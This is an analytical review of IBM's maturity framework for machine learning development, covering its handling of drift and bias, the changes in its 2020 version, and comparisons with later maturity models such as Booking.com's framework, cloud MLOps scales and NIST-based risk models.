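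The IBM authors use "misalignment" to mean a model's departure from its original purpose after retraining. In AI safety, the word often refers instead to an AI system pursuing goals that its developers never intended. In the IBM example, a team trains a model to detect sentiment in tweets, and some clients then use it on logs of calls between customers and agents. The model makes more mistakes on these, so the developers find the failures in the payload data and retrain it with call logs. The new mix of training data may make it worse at tweets. Retraining can also change the mix of labels. If callers complain more than tweeters do, the model may start to label too much text as negative.

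An average can hide misalignment just as it hides unfairness. Suppose tweets and call logs each make up half of the inputs, and retraining raises accuracy on call logs from 60% to 86% but lowers it on tweets from 90% to 84%. Average accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, but the model no longer meets a 90% goal on tweets, which it was built to handle.

Teams usually fix drift by retraining on recent data, which can cause misalignment. Akkiraju and colleagues recommend checking for misalignment after every update with purpose-built tools. In this example, a separate threshold for tweets would catch it, provided the team also refreshes the tweets as language changes.

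Akkiraju et al. don't discuss what to do if the original purpose is out of date. If most clients now analyse calls, slightly worse performance on tweets may be acceptable, or the company may prefer to maintain two models. The offering manager would have to make that choice and tell the clients who still analyse tweets. The sample table has no row for drift or misalignment, so a company's grades wouldn't show whether it checks for either.

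### What changed in 2020

The 2020 Springer chapter keeps the arguments about vague goals, declared biases and explanation almost word for word. Akkiraju and colleagues cut the passages on managing data and the separate advice on drift and misalignment. They still mention that payload data can help detect drift and misalignment, but they no longer define either term or give the tweet example. The title of the section that held this advice still ends with "Monitoring".

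They also cut the sentence that made the offering manager responsible for keeping a model free of undesirable biases. This person, now called the product manager, still sets the goals and declares the training data, but the text no longer gives anyone overall responsibility for fairness. They may have made the cuts only to save space, but a company that wants advice on monitoring should use the 2018 version.

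The chapter's main addition is "RACE your FACTS", a mnemonic for eight properties that a model should have. It should be robust, accurate, continuously improving, explainable, fair, accountable, transparent and secure. Akkiraju and colleagues write that they have presented practices for addressing these topics, but the coverage is uneven. Security has no section of its own. The nearest advice is to test models with inputs altered to fool them, which they present as a way to make models robust. The chapter adds accountability as a property but drops the offering manager's responsibility for bias, which was in the earlier version.

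*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives a similar list but adds safety and privacy. IBM's omission of privacy is notable because its framework relies on logging clients' real inputs, which can include their customers' emails and phone conversations.

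## How has it been received, and where does it stand among later maturity models?

The IBM framework has had a modest academic readership. In mid-2026, Crossref, a registry that tracks references between scholarly works, listed 47 works citing it. The true number is probably a little higher, since some works cite only the 2018 preprint.

*Artificial intelligence maturity model* (Sadiq et al., 2021) reviewed maturity models for AI as a whole and excluded those for narrower fields such as machine learning, which rules out IBM's framework.

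### IBM's 2021 white paper

Vaish and colleagues recommended the paper for assessing a machine learning process, but their division at IBM made the silver, gold and platinum scheme its standard method for grading products.

The 2021 scheme has criteria for security and data lineage, which the sample table leaves out. At the silver level, a feature's team knows where its data came from when the data arrive. At platinum, the team tracks the data through every transformation and publishes the record in the application. The 2021 scheme also includes correcting bias, which no level of the 2018 bias row requires. Even at silver, there is some reporting and people make corrections by hand, and at platinum the team assesses and corrects bias as standard practice.

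The framework's commercial criteria are less useful for measuring maturity. A feature is rated platinum for business impact if it influences more than 20% of revenue or of the deals IBM wins, and silver if it influences less than 5%. A mediocre feature in a bestselling product could therefore outscore an excellent one in a product that few people buy.

### Does it neglect ethics?

*Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (Vakkuri, Jantunen and colleagues, 2021) mentions the IBM framework alongside Microsoft's nine-stage workflow and another five-step model. It describes the three as "not particularly focused on the quality or ethical aspects" of developing AI.

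The complaint about quality is wrong about the IBM framework, since three of the nine rows in the sample table concern test metrics, quality measurement and error analysis. The complaint about ethics is fairer. Two rows deal with bias and explanation, but a team can reach level 4 on bias through awareness alone, and the table does not cover privacy.

Vakkuri and colleagues wanted a maturity model because ethics guidelines seemed to have failed. In an earlier survey of 211 companies, 106 of which developed AI products, they had found that published guidelines had no notable effect on practice. They considered either a maturity model devoted to ethics, which developers might find impractical, or a general AI maturity model that included ethics, which would be closer to the developers' own language. The IBM framework is already of the second kind. Vakkuri and colleagues ask whether existing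 models of this kind work, but they don't investigate.

They also point out that no general model suited start-ups and other small companies, which is a sound objection to IBM's framework as well.

### A comparison of 18 models

Haertel, Engelmann and colleagues compared maturity models more systematically in *Guiding Improvement in Data Science* (2025). They searched five databases, found 870 records and kept 18 maturity models for data science and related fields. They checked which of six project stages each model covers: understanding the business problem, preparing data, analysis, evaluation, deployment and use.

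The IBM framework is one of five maturity models that cover all six stages. It is also one of only six that cover evaluation, which means checking a machine learning model against the business's objectives. But the standard for coverage is low, because a maturity model only has to address one of a stage's activities. The IBM framework, for example, gets credit for deployment based on one short paragraph.

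Haertel and colleagues also checked the models against 18 common problems in data science projects. By a count of their results, the IBM framework addresses six: aligning objectives, developing models, setting a clear scope, retaining knowledge, making work reproducible and evaluating results. The average across all 18 models is about seven. The other four models that touch every stage address 13, 12, 8 and 5 problems.

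Four of the six problems that the IBM framework covers are missing from most of the models: evaluation of results (covered by four models), reproducibility (five), knowledge retention (five) and scope (six). The problems it omits are mostly covered by more models, such as data governance (13) and IT infrastructure (11). A company could therefore use the IBM table to supplement a broader model.

Some of the gaps may come from the version under review. Haertel and colleagues accepted only journal and conference papers from 2019 onwards, so they assessed the 2020 chapter, which no longer included the advice on data governance and data quality checks. Credit for those two topics would raise IBM's count to eight. It is harder to explain why they gave IBM no credit for roles and responsibilities, since the sample table lists a responsible person for every row.

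Haertel and colleagues judge IBM's treatment of organisational matters superficial. This seems right, because the framework assigns jobs to people but its table has no grades for how a company trains them, how teams communicate or whether senior managers support the work.

### Booking.com grades each system

Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, cite the IBM preprint as an example of a model that grades whole organisations. They work at the travel company Booking.com, which runs hundreds of machine learning systems. They grade each system separately because one company's systems can be at very different levels.

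Their framework has 25 attributes, including accuracy, test coverage, fairness and having a team that owns the system. For each attribute, a system has no gap (0 points), a small gap (1) or a large gap (2). The quality score is the share of possible gap points that the system avoids:

$$Q = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{total gap points}}{2 \times 25}\right)$$

One of their example reports describes a system with two large gaps and four small ones. The gaps add up to 8 of a possible 50 points, so the system's score is 84. Its maturity level is still only 1, because its code has no unit tests and level 2 requires tests that cover at least 20% of the code. The score works like an average, while the level depends on the weakest area. IBM's framework has no scoring rule, so each company has to choose between these two approaches unless it reports both.

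The level a system needs depends on its importance. A proof of concept needs level 1, an ordinary production system level 3 and a critical one level 5. A system is critical if it is in roughly the top third by number of requests, has more than four teams or products depending on it, generates more than 1% of annual revenue, or has strategic importance. This sensibly addresses a problem with IBM's table, which presents level 5 as the goal for everyone.

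Castelli and colleagues also put some requirements in a better order. They require even a proof of concept to have an owner and a check for undesired bias, whereas IBM leaves measuring bias to level 5. However, a team meets their fairness requirement only if it checks for bias and finds none, which gives it a reason not to check thoroughly.

Booking.com introduced the framework over two years. The typical quality score rose, the number of very poor systems fell, and compliance improved on almost every attribute. This is only weak evidence that the models themselves got better, because teams knew what raised the score, department leaders received monthly reports comparing their systems with the company average, and there was no comparison group.

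Booking.com's experiments are more convincing. The assessments had identified production systems that nobody retrained on a schedule, so the company compared them with simple, cheap alternatives in tests on users. In most cases the alternative was no worse. Similar tests of neglected older systems led the company to remove dozens of them, and business results improved in some of these tests.

One review also found that a model for suggesting departure airports had started recommending the most popular airport in the dataset after one of its data sources failed. Three teams shared responsibility for the use case, the model and the data, and none of them had the monitoring to catch the failure early.

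In these cases, the assessments found real and sometimes expensive problems. But the cases don't show that a system at level 5 performs better than one at level 3, or that a team needs five levels to find problems that a plain checklist might have found just as well.

### Validation

There appears to be no published test of the IBM framework in an organisation, which is common among maturity models. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef et al., 2025) cites a review of 409 articles from 1973 to 2017, of which only 12 (3%) dealt with validation. Several articles can be about the same model, so the share of models tested could be higher or lower than 3%.

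John, Olsson and Bosch (2025) did much more than IBM to check their maturity model with practitioners. Their paper, *An empirical guide to MLOps adoption*, covers MLOps, the practices and tools for deploying, monitoring and updating models in regular use. They interviewed nine people at seven Swedish organisations, including a bank, a mining company and a games company, and then presented a draft of the model to 12 practitioners from six other companies at a workshop. They also gathered detailed feedback from five companies and revised the model.

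Their model has five stages: ad hoc, DataOps (standard, automated handling of data), manual MLOps, automated MLOps and Kaizen MLOps (named after the Japanese term for continuous improvement). They placed one project from each of the first seven organisations on this scale and compared its actual stage with the one it should reach, given its regulatory and operational needs. Only two projects were close to their target stage. A project to predict when people would answer the phone for survey interviews should have been at the top stage but was at the second.

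This work tests whether practitioners find the model complete and recognisable, but not whether companies that move up the scale get better results, a question researchers did try to answer for the CMM. The interviews also raise a doubt about the order of the stages. John and colleagues put data first in their own scale, but they found that companies adopt practices according to the tools and skills they already have, instead of moving from data to models to operations.

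They don't cite the IBM paper, so their model is best seen as a parallel development.

### Levels of automation

The best-known MLOps scales come from cloud providers. John and colleagues summarise three of them.

| Provider | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Google | Manual process; automated training pipeline; automated building, testing and release of the pipeline |
| Microsoft | No MLOps; automation for ordinary software only; automated training; automated deployment; full automation |
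| Amazon | Initial; repeatable; reliable; scalable |

Google's and Microsoft's levels measure automation. A company can place itself on them fairly easily because it can check whether its release process is automatic. But the levels barely address whether a model's goal is sensible or its results are fair, so a team could reach the top of either scale and still release biased models. IBM's rows on goals, error types and bias cover these questions, though less precisely.

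John and colleagues object that the three scales ignore outside constraints such as regulation and assume a company has the size, infrastructure and budget to progress. They add that the scales don't suit a company that wants to skip a stage. Much of this applies to IBM's framework too, although its separate rows let a company choose what to work on first.

Microsoft's scale has attracted users who might have chosen IBM's. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework developed with a group of Swedish public agencies, companies and research institutes that included IBM. It uses Microsoft's five levels to assess an organisation's maturity and matches its advice to each stage. An organisation at the lowest level should run small trials and avoid over-engineering, while one with automated training can start to standardise its processes. Microsoft's scale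 suits this purpose better than IBM's because it is simpler and gives an organisation one grade rather than nine.

### Models built on risk management and on the CMM

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) builds a maturity model on NIST's AI risk management framework. It cites IBM's 2021 white paper but not the 2018 or 2020 paper, so it too is a parallel development in the tradition the CMM started.

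Their questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues". An assessor rates a company's work on each as low, medium or high in three respects: how much of NIST's advice it covers, how robust it is (for example, whether it is regular, systematic and properly funded) and how many kinds of people contribute to it. A low rating is worth one point, a medium two and a high three, and the total determines a grade from 1 to 5. Suppose a bank tests its loan model for every relevant kind of bias under a well-funded company policy, but never consults applicants or anyone else outside the bank. It gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points, for a grade of 3.

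The assessor must give evidence for each grade, which is a clear improvement on IBM's bias row. The questionnaire also separates measuring a problem from acting on it, and averages the grades for each kind of activity. A company with high grades for policy and low grades for everything else may be writing rules that it doesn't follow. Dotan and colleagues had reason to look for this. In a study they cite of large companies in 2022, 76% had made some public show of commitment to AI ethics, such as a pledge or a specialist hire, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models.

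Their model shares two weaknesses with IBM's framework. They expect assessors to grade the same evidence very differently. The model also scores a company on its processes rather than its results, so a company could score well while its systems still treat people unfairly.

Dotan and colleagues also distrust maturity models written by technology companies, which have a commercial interest in what counts as good practice. The same suspicion could apply to IBM's framework, which covers how to build a model at length but includes very little about whether to build it.

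In 2026, two organisations with close ties to the CMM released AI maturity models. One was the CMMI Institute, which maintains the CMM's successor. The other was the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the CMM and worked with the consulting firm Accenture on its AI model. Both could draw directly on the CMM, so any resemblance to IBM's five levels is weak evidence of IBM's influence.

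### Akkiraju's later work

Akkiraju's work at NVIDIA continues some of the practical advice but not the maturity scale. In 2024 she and her colleagues there published FACTS, a framework for building company chatbots that stands for freshness, architectures, cost, testing and security. The same acronym appears in "RACE your FACTS" from the 2020 IBM chapter, but only the S, for security, has the same meaning in both. The clearest continuation is the 2025 NVIDIA work on an assistant for employees, which applied the 2018 advice on payload data and error types.
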